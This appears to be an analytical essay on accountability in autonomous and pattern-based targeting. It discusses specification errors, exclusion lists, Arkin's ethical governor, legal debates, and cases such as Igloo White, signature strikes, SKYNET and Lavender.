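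Replacing a gunner with a drone that strikes targets matching a profile also removes a potential witness to a wrongful order. A gunner who balks at an order may argue on the radio, complain to a superior or talk to a reporter years later, so investigators can learn that someone thought the order was wrong.

*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critiques that depend on the weapon not being human. Lieblich himself grants that fear, prejudice and sadism are common on the battlefield, and doubts that arguments from human nature can settle anything. Soldiers under fire rarely refuse orders, and an artillery crew ten miles away may have no idea whom it is shelling. Still, the argument about witnesses holds even if soldiers are not kind, as long as a few of them notice and remember what happened.

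### Wrongful strikes that look like normal operation

Suppose that the people labelling training images marked every lorry with a canvas cover as military, and the weapon later destroys a lorry carrying flour. Its self-test shows no fault, its engagement log shows a match above the threshold, and the warhead went off where it should have. An investigator who compares the strike with the specification will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the specification. If a pilot bombs the wrong building, by contrast, an investigator can see that the building hit was not the one in the order.

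When a detector has an admitted error rate, it is also hard to tell from a few wrongful strikes whether the true rate is higher. Say a manufacturer states that 1% of civilian vehicles will wrongly match, but in one region the true figure is 3%. If 100 civilian vehicles pass the weapon, the expected number of false matches is one at the stated rate and three at the true rate. But even if the stated rate were right and the errors were independent, three or more false matches would occur about 8% of the time, so anyone investigating three wrongful strikes would struggle to rule out bad luck. With 1,000 vehicles, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, and luck no longer explains 30. Officials who examine each strike separately could keep finding nothing unusual long after the combined record was enough to show that the stated rate was wrong.

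A government can also present a bad decision as an accident when no software is involved. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls that the United States called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident". It called the 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children, a "tragic mistake". Software adds a technical record that seems to confirm this kind of account.

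Copying a wrong choice into many weapons makes it more dangerous. If 100 crews each meet a certain type of water tanker, and each crew has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a military fuel truck, about five tankers will be hit. If the crews are replaced with 100 copies of one detector that has a 5% chance of having learned the same confusion, the average over many such detectors is still five, but in any one war either no tankers or all 100 will be hit. In practice the difference is smaller, because crews share training and prejudices, and copies of a detector scan the tankers from different angles.

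Repetition does help investigators, because a hundred identical errors are far easier to notice than five scattered ones. One correction can also fix every copy. These advantages depend on somebody collecting the cases and on the correction arriving in time. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day late. Standing orders spread mistakes too, because a bad assumption in an army's rules about who counts as a fighter will reach every unit that follows them.

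### Sorting people by pattern

Brehm's main objection concerns weapons that select people. In *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, she starts from "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers don't know. The legal categories include membership of an organised armed group, direct participation in hostilities, and being out of the fight through wounds or surrender. Applying these categories requires judgment about the particular circumstances, and sensors measure none of the categories directly. Brehm argues that carrying a detected firearm does not make someone a lawful target, even if the system adds data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

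The choice of proxy therefore replaces a legal question with a measurable one, and the record covers only the latter. A log might show a rifle, a group of four and a road at night, but it will not show a conclusion that these people were taking part in hostilities, because nobody reached one. Brehm, in a passage Moyes quotes in his paper for Article 36, writes that sorting people by correlations "always entails a certain error rate", and she questions whether anyone can adequately turn a person's circumstances into a "pattern of life".

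Her own example, the signature strike, supplies a good reply. As she acknowledges, human agents intervene before and during every such strike, so people were sorting by pattern without leaving the decision to software. Her objection is to sorting by pattern, and it would apply equally to an analyst with a checklist. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues instead that critics of autonomous weapons misread the principle of distinction. If the principle forbids only indiscriminate attacks and making civilians the object of attack, a mistaken match is not automatically a breach. But someone who knowingly adopts a proxy that fits many civilians can hardly describe the resulting deaths as mistakes.

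### How an exclusion list reverses the presumption of civilian status

Moyes objects to coding "protected" objects, though the rule looks humane. Additional Protocol I defines combatants and military objectives, and treats everyone and everything else as civilian. An exclusion list reverses this, as the ambulance with muddy markings showed, because designers have to name what the weapon should spare.

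According to Moyes, this shifts the burden onto civilians to identify themselves and responsibility away from commanders. It can also mislead a reviewer, because the program contains no explicit instruction to attack unmarked ambulances. The reviewer sees an instruction to spare marked ones and may count it as a safeguard, although that instruction combined with a broad profile permits the weapon to strike unmarked ones.

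An exclusion by itself can only prevent strikes. If one is added to an otherwise unchanged weapon used in the same place, the weapon will hit the same number of protected objects or fewer. This is a strong argument that exclusions are not harmful in themselves. The danger is that people will trust them to catch errors and take more risks as a result. Designers may accept a cruder profile, or a commander may send the weapon into a town he would otherwise have avoided.

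Brehm finds the same shift in a measure meant to protect people. If a weapon can't tell civilians from fighters, an army can clear an area, control access to it and let the weapon operate inside. Armies already fence and mark minefields for similar reasons. Brehm fears that anyone still found in the zone will have to show that he is not a target, although the law puts that burden on the attacker. The person may be too old to leave or may not have heard the warning.

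### Criteria that outsiders cannot read

People who live under such a weapon generally don't know what would make it fire. A farmer could stop, raise his hands and shout to a sentry, but he can't tell whether digging by the road at night is dangerous if the target profile is unpublished. If the weapon kills him, his family will have the same difficulty working out why it fired. Brehm argues that someone must be able to explain intelligibly how the input led to the classification, so that courts can punish those responsible and relatives can learn the truth. She thinks corporate and military secrecy makes this doubtful.

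Secrecy and opacity are separate obstacles, and declassification would remove only the first. Every officer who sees the rule "heavier than 10 kg" will understand it, even if the state classifies it. But a state could publish all the weights of a learned detector and readers would still not understand how it decides. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, describe opaque models as giving up transparency for performance, and warn that military incentives push armed forces towards such models.

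Armies also keep rules of engagement and target lists secret, with some reason, since an enemy who knew the profile could avoid matching it. That justifies keeping the criteria from the public during a war, but not from a closed inquiry. Responsible Statecraft proposes compulsory disclosure for reviews after a strike, and independent investigators with a right of access, as in civil aviation. It also argues that states would welcome such monitoring if their systems were as precise as claimed. This is less convincing, because even a state with a very precise weapon would have reasons to hide how it works.

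### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how software obscures responsibility well before governments began to discuss these weapons. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), she identified four barriers to accountability, which she called many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. One of her main cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

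"Many hands" refers to harm that results from the work of many people, none of whom did enough to seem clearly at fault. The Therac-25's makers, for example, had dropped hardware safeguards found on earlier models and relied on software, while hospital operators had grown used to frequent error messages. In a weapon program, the people involved are labellers, engineers, testers, buyers and the crew that loads the settings. Brehm observes that the law of war addresses those who plan or decide on an attack, meaning commanders rather than sensor technicians or program designers. The people who made the decisive choice may therefore not be among those usually questioned, while the commander who is questioned knew little. Bombing raids also involve many people, but armies deal with this by making a named officer answerable for the whole operation. They could likewise require a signature for each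 target profile.

Nissenbaum worried that people treat bugs as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault. A spokesman who blames a strike on a "software fault" suggests that no one intended it, which is wrong if the cause was a specification error. Although she did not deny that large programs contain bugs, she wanted an agreed standard of care so that others could distinguish faults caused by carelessness from those that careful makers miss. The Dhahran inquiry shows this is possible, because its investigators found both the faulty calculation and the Army's vague warning about long running times.

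In her account, people make a scapegoat of the computer because it stands between them and the outcome. Crootof's title directs the blame back to the Pentagon. Some critics of autonomous weapons unintentionally help the people responsible avoid blame by vividly describing the machine as the one deciding. Responsible Statecraft, for example, complains that no court can summon "the entity that determines who dies", meaning the AI system. But a court can summon the people who chose the categories, the labels and the threshold.

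Ownership without liability means that a software company claims full rights over a program but disclaims responsibility for the harm it causes. A weapon maker might keep its training images and source code as trade secrets, so that the army firing the weapon cannot check how it was trained to recognise a truck. After a wrongful strike, the army can refer questions to the company, which can reply that it doesn't choose where anyone uses its product. Buyers of office software have little choice about such terms, but a defence ministry can refuse to buy a detector unless the contract lets its own staff inspect the training images' labels.

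## The case that a written rule is easier to inspect than a human decision

Defenders of coded targeting criteria start from the fact that a defence ministry can inspect a detector's training labels, if its contract allows it, but nobody can inspect a soldier's judgment in that way. Suppose a sentry at a checkpoint shoots at a car he takes for an attacker's and later explains that it was coming too fast. Nobody made him decide beforehand how fast was too fast, and he may have settled on this reason only after learning that a family was inside.

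Suppose the army instead installs a gun that fires at any vehicle passing a certain sign at more than 60 km/h. Somebody had to choose that number, and others can ask why. Before arming the gun, reviewers can test the rule on a month of recorded traffic. If 12 of 4,000 civilian cars exceeded the limit, the army learns before anyone has died that the gun would have fired on those 12. Once in use, the gun can store the speed that triggered each shot. If 60 turns out to be too low, the army can correct every copy of the software, which is faster and more reliable than retraining every sentry.

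A gun's written rule is a better guide to what it will do than an equally readable paper order is to what a sentry will do. A sentry ordered to shoot when a vehicle reaches 60 km/h may misjudge the speed, lose his nerve or take pity on the driver. The gun will follow its rule, apart from bugs and faulty sensors. The rule is less useful as a record of why anyone chose it, because a reader can't tell whether "60" came from a study of past attacks or from a guess unless somebody wrote that down too.

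### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots may one day distinguish legitimate targets better than people can in the confusion of battle, and so kill fewer civilians. In the late 2000s, he and his colleagues designed a program to keep such a robot within the law of war. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

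When the control software proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then loads the rules that apply to the mission. Rules from the law of war stay in a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The mission's rules of engagement go into a separate, short-term store.

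The governor checks the prohibitions first and suppresses the attack if the statements match any of them. If none match, it checks for a matching obligation, a rule that requires force, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is no such obligation, it suppresses the attack. If there is one, it searches for the way of attacking that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings. A table sets the acceptable harm for targets of each level of importance, and the governor suppresses the attack if every option exceeds that limit.

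After blocking an attack, the governor reports which rule stopped it. Each rule has a logical form for the machine, a description in words for people, its legal origin, and a flag showing whether it is switched on. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor only in a computer simulation, with an imaginary drone and invented figures for acceptable harm. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted zone. The governor suppressed the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor permitted an attack from a position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

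These tests show what a reader can learn from written rules and how easily a description of them can mislead. The rule that protected the funeral concerned landmarks, not mourners, so it would not have stopped an attack on the same funeral in an open field. This is clear from the rule's logical form, but someone who reads only the description, which refers to protecting cultural property, may miss it. In the taxi case, an investigator could find the table entry that made the passengers' deaths acceptable, but would have much more trouble finding out what value a pilot had placed on their lives.

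Both tests assumed that the drone had correctly identified the soldiers and the convoy, which is the hardest part in a real war. They show that the program applied its rules in two invented situations. Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, reproduces the summary of an earlier report in which Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin also told Hyman he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

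The obligations raise a different problem, because the coded rule requires an attack on an enemy convoy that the law only permits. *Programmed to Obey* makes this objection to autonomous weapons in general, but in this case the rule is written down, so a reviewer can see the words "must be engaged" and question whoever wrote them.

### Turning ethical attributes into weights

Arkin's table needs a source for its numbers. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) try to calculate how much different ethical considerations should count. Their work, partly funded by the US Defense Department, deals mainly with testing, in which a computer may run so many scenarios that no commander could judge each one. They add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method when deciding whether to fire.

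The method gives more weight to attributes that help distinguish situations. Akay and colleagues conclude that casualties should count for less if they stay high in every scenario. This is reasonable for a tester looking for a measure that varies, since a constant can't change a ranking, but it would be a strange reason for giving deaths less weight in a weapon.

In the example, an autonomous weapon faces a light armoured formation in two scenarios. Each scenario is scored for force protection, which roughly stands for military advantage, and for proportionality, where a higher score makes a strike more acceptable. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. All the data are synthetic, with 1,200 values drawn from a distribution that stands in for a simulation. The weights for the two scores were calculated in three ways, and using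 the weapon counts as preferable in the scenario with the higher weighted total.

| Basis for the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each attribute | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Entropy compared with the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Difference from an expert's figures | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

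Scenario 1 ranks first whenever force protection has a weight above about 0.46, so the first two results are close to the point where the order changes. The expert's figures reverse the ranking, but they don't directly measure how much proportionality matters, because its weight grows with the gap between the expert's figures and the simulated ones. If the expert's figures for proportionality had matched the simulated ones exactly, proportionality would have had no weight.

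The first method has a problem that anyone can find by comparing the formula with the explanation. Akay and colleagues want an attribute to count for more the more its variance differs between the scenarios. The variance splits 20 to 80 for proportionality and 74 to 26 for force protection, so proportionality should receive the larger weight. But the formula gives more weight to attributes with higher entropy, and entropy is highest when the split is even, so the formula favours force protection. Reversing it to fit the explanation gives proportionality a weight of about 0.62 and puts Scenario 2 first. This is good evidence for the defenders of written rules, since nobody could check a commander's intuition this way. It also shows that publishing a formula is of little use unless somebody checks it.

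Akay and colleagues' calculation begins after people have made most of the important judgments, including what counts as harm and how to measure it. They assume that someone has already found acceptable measures for the ethical attributes, and that the decision-maker has approved each measure and its range, which is supposed to reflect the attribute's importance. Their definitions put every score between 0 and 1, yet the averages in the example run from 4 to 15, and they do not explain what that range means. They also assume reliable target recognition and leave principles that nobody can measure to the commander.

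### Sassòli's legal case

In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Marco Sassòli (2014) sees an advantage in making these judgments in advance. Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, had seen people commit many violations in armed conflicts, though he concedes that those conflicts involved no robots. He thinks it is more reasonable to expect someone who builds a weapon in a "peaceful workplace" to respect the law than to expect this of a soldier on the battlefield. He also argues that a machine can wait until the last suitable moment before using force because it doesn't hate, tire or fear for its life.

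His argument requires that the weapon be able to perceive the information the law requires and apply the law to it, and that its makers ensure it will not do things they did not want. He also asks for clear accountability for producers and programmers, constant updates on military advantage, and an agreed way of comparing machines with people. When he wrote, he thought no weapon could yet select targets on its own in an open, changing environment, so his case concerns what such a weapon might achieve if it met these conditions.

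Writing targeting rules in a peaceful workplace removes panic as a cause of wrongful strikes, but it also gives engineers time to write an unlawful rule deliberately. That time should make the rule easier to judge, because someone who spent three months writing it can't claim to have acted in the heat of battle. But even a calm engineer can't see the place where the weapon will be used.

Sassòli's most contentious claim is that targeting decisions involve no subjective value judgments that a machine could not make. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, points out that Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and the just war tradition would give a programmer very different rules to enter. A defender can reply that a weapon needs to follow the law, not a complete moral theory. But applying the law requires judging how much civilian harm is excessive, and other lawyers who defend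 these weapons accept that this judgment is subjective.

### Setting the acceptable doubt in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) call choosing a limit for civilian harm "a very subjective endeavour". They still think people could enter such a limit before launch, because the law requires it to be reasonable, not precise. They suggest, for example, that a limit of one civilian death for destroying an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting.

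They propose the same approach for doubt about a target's identity. In their reading, the presumption of civilian status bars an attack only when the doubt is large enough to make a reasonable attacker with the same information hesitate. A weapon could combine sensor readings to estimate the probability that someone is a combatant, which a child's size would lower and a missile launch would raise. It would hold fire if the remaining doubt exceeded a preset level.

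Schmitt and Thurnher allow more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quieter place. The level of doubt a weapon permits could be fixed, with commanders using the weapon only where that level is reasonable. Commanders could also adjust the level before launch, or operators could change it remotely, for example if they learned that displaced civilians had entered the area. More advanced systems might adjust it themselves according to programmed variables.

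Making the rule more flexible may bring the weapon closer to what a reasonable attacker would do, but it makes the decision harder to inspect. A reviewer has only one number to question if the limit on doubt is fixed, but if it changes during flight, the reviewer needs the formula for changing it, the data the formula used and a record of the limit when the weapon struck. Under the threshold formula, raising the limit from 5% to 10% doubt roughly halves the weight given to a wrongful strike.

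Schmitt and Thurnher do not assign the choice to a particular office. On proportionality, they hold the people who launch the weapon, program it or revise its criteria fully responsible. A ministry could take legal advice before setting a limit, but it would know little about a particular road. A commander would know the road better but would be under more pressure to accept doubt. One practical option is for the ministry to set a maximum that commanders could lower but not raise, with a named person signing each value.

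Outsiders would probably see neither number. In a 2013 report excerpted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, described weapon reviews as "internal introspection, not external inspection". He accepted that nobody can oblige states to disclose the results, but wanted them to be more open about their procedures. If a commander chooses the level after the review, even the reviewers may not see it, although they can examine the range the software permits.

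These proposals would not allow the weapons in every case. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that if a readily available human-controlled weapon would achieve the same result with less civilian harm, the law forbids using the autonomous one. They draw the opposite conclusion where the autonomous weapon would cause less civilian harm, and warn that a ban could then lead to more civilian deaths. Both conclusions depend on knowing how often people and machines make mistakes.

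### Heller's comparison and Bo's reply

In *Beyond the Ban*, Heller and Lena Trabucco compared how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law. Heller developed the comparison in his 2023 article, arguing that soldiers suffer from negative emotions and biases such as anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression. He expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets. In his view, any gap in accountability they create is a concern only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". For instance, a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime.

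Marta Bo replied in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that this argument compares people with machines, though armed forces rarely use them separately. States plan to combine the two, and Britain's defence ministry calls this its default approach. People choose the data and code the target profiles, while software influences what commanders see and decide, so errors can arise from the combination.

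Suppose a detector wrongly flags ten civilian lorries and an officer checks each one before an attack. If he rejects nine, one lorry is wrongly struck. If the same officer has come to trust the same detector and rejects only five, five are wrongly struck. Testing the detector or the officer alone would not reveal the second result, and in both cases the log would record that a person had approved each strike.

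Bo also questions whether anyone can make Heller's comparison. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate, and military secrecy surrounds the subject. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and a machine's accuracy rate comes from a sample that may not resemble the next war. She adds that studies in medicine have found that people tolerate AI errors less than human errors, so even good figures might not settle how much error to accept.

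Bo's reply is a strong objection to the claim that autonomous weapons will prove more accurate, but a weaker one to the case for inspection. Figures on human errors are lacking partly because armies record human decisions poorly. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on air strikes in which the analyst blames the commander for pressing for an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent. A written target profile would at least give investigators one part of that process to examine. Bo is right that they would still need to find out how people chose the profile and used its results.

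### Learned detectors and secret code

The gun at the checkpoint measured speed, which a reviewer can understand. Arkin's governor had to identify the people at the funeral as soldiers, and a modern weapon would probably use a learned detector for that. The rule "do not attack near a hospital" would still be easy to read, but the weapon would rely on a model's weights to recognise the hospital. A reviewer who approved the rule would have inspected only the last step of the decision.

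The same problem affects the protection of people who stop fighting. Arkin's design includes an instruction to hold fire and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner if a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded. According to Bo, many states recognise that training a system to identify such people is still difficult. ICRC (2026) warns that compliance is especially difficult in attacks on people, because their status can change rapidly before a strike. Reviewers who read a well-written surrender rule may therefore trust a protection that the sensors cannot provide.

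A learned detector keeps some of the advantages of a written rule. Testers can run it on recorded scenes, every copy can behave alike, and the weapon can log the score that led to a strike. Correcting it is harder. An engineer who changes a speed in a written rule from 60 km/h to 80 can work out which cars the change affects, but retraining a detector to recognise ambulances may alter its response to other vehicles, so testers have to start again. Bellaby argues that machine learning moves the decision further from the people who operate the weapon without reducing their responsibility for it. If so, operators answer for strike conditions that they may be unable to read.

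Secrecy limits who can inspect even the simplest rule. Military lawyers may have access to it, but they work for the institution that wrote it. A bereaved family can't see a classified speed limit, just as they can't see what a sentry was thinking. A state could let cleared outside inspectors submit test cases and learn only whether the weapon would fire. If the gun's limit were a whole number between 1 and 256 km/h, eight well-chosen cases would be enough to find it, so an army would not want an enemy to have the same access. A learned detector has no single number to find, so inspectors would need to test thousands of scenes, and would then know for certain only how it had treated those.

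## What earlier pattern-based targeting wrote into its criteria

Outsiders know some of the criteria behind a few targeting programmes, usually because somebody leaked them or talked to a reporter. Four such programmes, from the Vietnam War to the war in Gaza, used sensor readings, observed behaviour or phone data to infer who or what might be a target. None was an autonomous weapon system, because people still approved the strikes. But somebody had to decide how to interpret the data, and the person approving a strike sometimes knew little beyond what the data showed.

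### Igloo White

In late 1967 the US Air Force began using a secret system to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, aircraft dropped sensors along the trail, and other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a surveillance centre. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors at 20,000.

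Most of the sensors detected sound and vibration, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Sensor-Oriented Anti-Infiltration Program Begins*, and staff at the centre in Thailand used computers to infer troops and convoys from the signals. If three sensors 400 metres apart picked up a rumble at one-minute intervals, something was moving along the road at 24 km/h, too fast for porters on foot but about right for a truck. The signal did not show whose truck it was, so planners assumed that traffic on the trail was North Vietnamese. This was a fairly good assumption on a military supply route, but no sensor could test it. Correll mentions a discarded plan to train pigeons to carry explosives onto trucks. Like the microphones, the pigeons could not tell a communist truck from any other.

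Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved the project after a group of scientists known as the Jasons advised that it would work. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration, staff at the centre verified each target and notified commanders, who sent the nearest attack aircraft. These people could stop a strike, but the staff in Thailand could not see the road and had to check one set of data against another. Aircrews sometimes bombed the place where a convoy should have been by then, without seeing any trucks. The programme also scattered small mines called Gravel among some of the sensors, according to *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, an Air Force report, and these mines exploded without anyone's approval.

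The Air Force measured results in trucks destroyed, and many American officials did not believe its figures. A 1971 Senate staff report on Laos noted that the previous year's claims exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy thought were in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance aircraft found far fewer wrecks than the claims implied, and airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater". The North Vietnamese may have towed away or repaired some of the missing trucks, and they could import new ones, so the wreck count alone doesn't show how large the error was. But crews attacking at night often had little more evidence than a flash or a fire, and if they already believed a convoy was there, they had reason to report the fire as a truck.

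This dispute was about how many trucks the bombs had destroyed. A count of burning vehicles could not show whether the people and vehicles the bombs hit belonged to the enemy.

### Signature strikes

From the 2000s the United States used armed drones to kill suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Personality strikes targeted people whose names the attackers knew, while signature strikes targeted unidentified people. Brehm's objection to sorting by pattern starts from signature strikes. Englund's *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* gives two examples of incriminating behaviour: appearing with weapons at a place that terrorists are known to use, and communicating with known terrorists. Observers typically watched for several days before a strike.

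The government did not publish the signatures. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously. One told the New York Times of a joke that the CIA "sees three guys doing jumping jacks" and suspects a training camp. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* reports that President Obama authorised signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen and that many observers thought the criteria too lax.

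In a 2013 article, *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, Heller examined the reported signatures one at a time. He accepted some as legally adequate, such as transporting weapons or handling explosives. He rejected others, including being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, and consorting with known militants. His test is whether the behaviour, if observed correctly, is enough to make someone a lawful target. Someone who plants a bomb is taking part in hostilities, even if the observers don't know who he is. A man's age and where he lives don't establish that, since a farmer could fit the same description.

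Heller's article shows how a lawyer can strike two bad criteria from a written list and keep the rest. But he had to assemble his list from press reports, and even a signature that sounds adequate on paper depends on what an observer can see from the air. In January 2015 an American strike killed an al-Qaeda leader, Ahmad Farouq, and two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The pattern had correctly led the attackers to an al-Qaeda site, but they had not seen from the air that Farouq or the hostages were there.

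In August 2012, three young men came to the Yemeni village of Khashamir and demanded to speak to Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. He met them in the open with his relative Waleed, a policeman, because he thought this was safest. A drone strike killed all five. *Death by Data* describes it as a likely signature strike, though the government never explained it to the family. If so, the observers saw a man meeting three suspects, which looks the same whether he is joining them or telling them they are wrong.

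The way officials counted the dead made such errors hard to find. In 2012 officials told the New York Times that the government in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In 2016 the government denied that it counted every such man near a target as a combatant. If officials did use the rule, they were checking their results with much the same proxy as in the weakest signatures. Under that rule, if a strike killed ten men and three were shopkeepers, the official count would record no civilian deaths unless someone produced evidence about those three, and the relatives who had the evidence might not know where to send it.

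In 2016 the administration estimated that its strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Independent estimates ranged from 207 to 801. The official release left out the dates and places of the deaths, so human rights groups could not compare it with their own records case by case. Missing information on both sides may explain part of the gap, but without that comparison nobody could work out how much came from the definition of a combatant.

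People approved every signature strike, a step that would have been lost with a weapon that fires when it detects a matching pattern. Obama signalled in May 2013 that he would phase out signature strikes, and the Trump administration reportedly brought them back in 2017.

### SKYNET

Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, tried to use machine learning to find al-Qaeda couriers, who carried messages by hand. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of secret slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and the news site The Intercept published, describes the search. The analysts knew of a few phones that they believed couriers used, and wanted to know whether a program could find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan.

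The program compared 80 features of each phone's calls and movements. According to Ars Technica, it also treated switching a phone off or swapping its SIM card as a possible attempt to avoid surveillance. The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They held back each one in turn, trained the program on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the one held back. They assumed the random phones belonged to innocent people, which was reasonable because couriers are rare.

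Their best method was a random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees. They chose a threshold at which it missed half the couriers and wrongly matched 0.18% of the other phones. They then added to the training data phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate of false matches fell to 0.008%. Selecting examples this way can narrow the definition of a courier without anyone announcing it, because a courier who travelled like everybody else would not have been included.

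The slides also give the number of highest-scoring phones that were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance by the agency. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each error rate to all 55 million phones.

| Training examples | False matches, when half the couriers are missed | Tasked phones in the top 500 | Tasked phones in the top 100 | False matches implied for 55 million phones |
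|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 | 27.5 million |
| Seven known courier phones | 0.18% | 5 | 1 | 99,000 |
| Known phones plus those from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 | 4,400 |

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) gives a figure of 99,000 false matches. Data scientist Patrick Ball's figure of 15,000 applies the lower error rate to Pakistan's whole population, but the NSA scanned only 55 million phones, and a phone does not always correspond to one person. Applying that rate to the phones gives 4,400 false matches. Unless Pakistan had thousands of al-Qaeda couriers, even that many would greatly outnumber the true matches, as in the earlier example of two military vehicles among a thousand.

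Both rates rest on very little data. The 0.008% rate represents eight false matches in a test on 100,000 phones. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with about 1,900 to 8,700 false matches in the full population. The share of couriers found is far less certain. Finding three or four of seven is consistent with a true success rate as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because a model should be tested on records it wasn't trained on. This criticism is partly wrong for the seven couriers, since the analysts did leave each courier's phone out of the training data before testing on it. But the slides don't make clear whether the same 100,000 random phones were used for both training and testing, which would make the false-match rate look too low. The seven couriers may also have belonged to the same few groups and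 travelled in the same way, which would make it easier to find one of them from the other six than to find an unrelated courier. Experts consulted for SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* also criticised the training data and the validation.

The tasked phones are weaker evidence than the analysts believed. They took having 21 of them in the top 500 as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result shows that the program picked phones people had already put under surveillance far more often than chance would. If those people had been suspicious of the wrong behaviour, the program would have scored well by repeating their mistake. A detector has the same problem when its test labels come from the same disputed source as its training labels. The result also doesn't show how many of the other 479 phones were new suspects and how many were false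 matches.

The highest-scoring user on one slide, among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, was Ahmad Zaidan. He was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden before the attacks of September 2001. The slide lists him both as a member of al-Qaeda and as an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan denies belonging to al-Qaeda. His job required him to travel to dangerous areas and meet militants, so his phone moved much as a courier's would. He was an unsurprising match for an agency looking for people who might lead it to al-Qaeda's leaders, but the same match would be indefensible as a reason to kill someone.

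Nobody has shown that a strike followed from SKYNET's scores alone. Ars Technica's article suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, but the slides describe their results as preliminary, and an agency that wants to follow a courier has a reason not to kill him. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. His statement supports the claim that phone data contributed to strikes, but it doesn't connect any of them to SKYNET.

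People also reviewed the case after a phone looked suspicious and before a missile was fired. Intelligence analysts summarised what they knew about a suspect on a "baseball card", added operational details and sent the file up through the ranks. According to a leaked study described in MTV Lebanon's *Guns Don't Kill People, Algorithms Do that Now*, the president took 58 days on average to approve a target, and forces then had 60 days to carry out the strike. That left time to find out that a suspect was a journalist, but the people who made the slides already knew this about Zaidan and still labelled him a member.

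The court cases revealed nothing about the criteria beyond what the leak had shown. Zaidan sued the US government, believing that it had put him on its list of people to kill, and in 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculative. He had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The claim of his fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, went ahead because he had survived five bombings in Syria in three months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then dismissed it because of state secrets (*Zaidan et al v. Trump et al*, 2019). *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* (Klehm, 2021) reports that an appeals court ended his suit in January 2021 because he lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

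### Lavender

The best-known claim that people acted on such scores concerns Israel's war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, describes a system that rated the people of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI systems in the war. According to the Guardian's account, reprinted in Ednews' *Interesting revelation*, all six said Lavender had played a central part.

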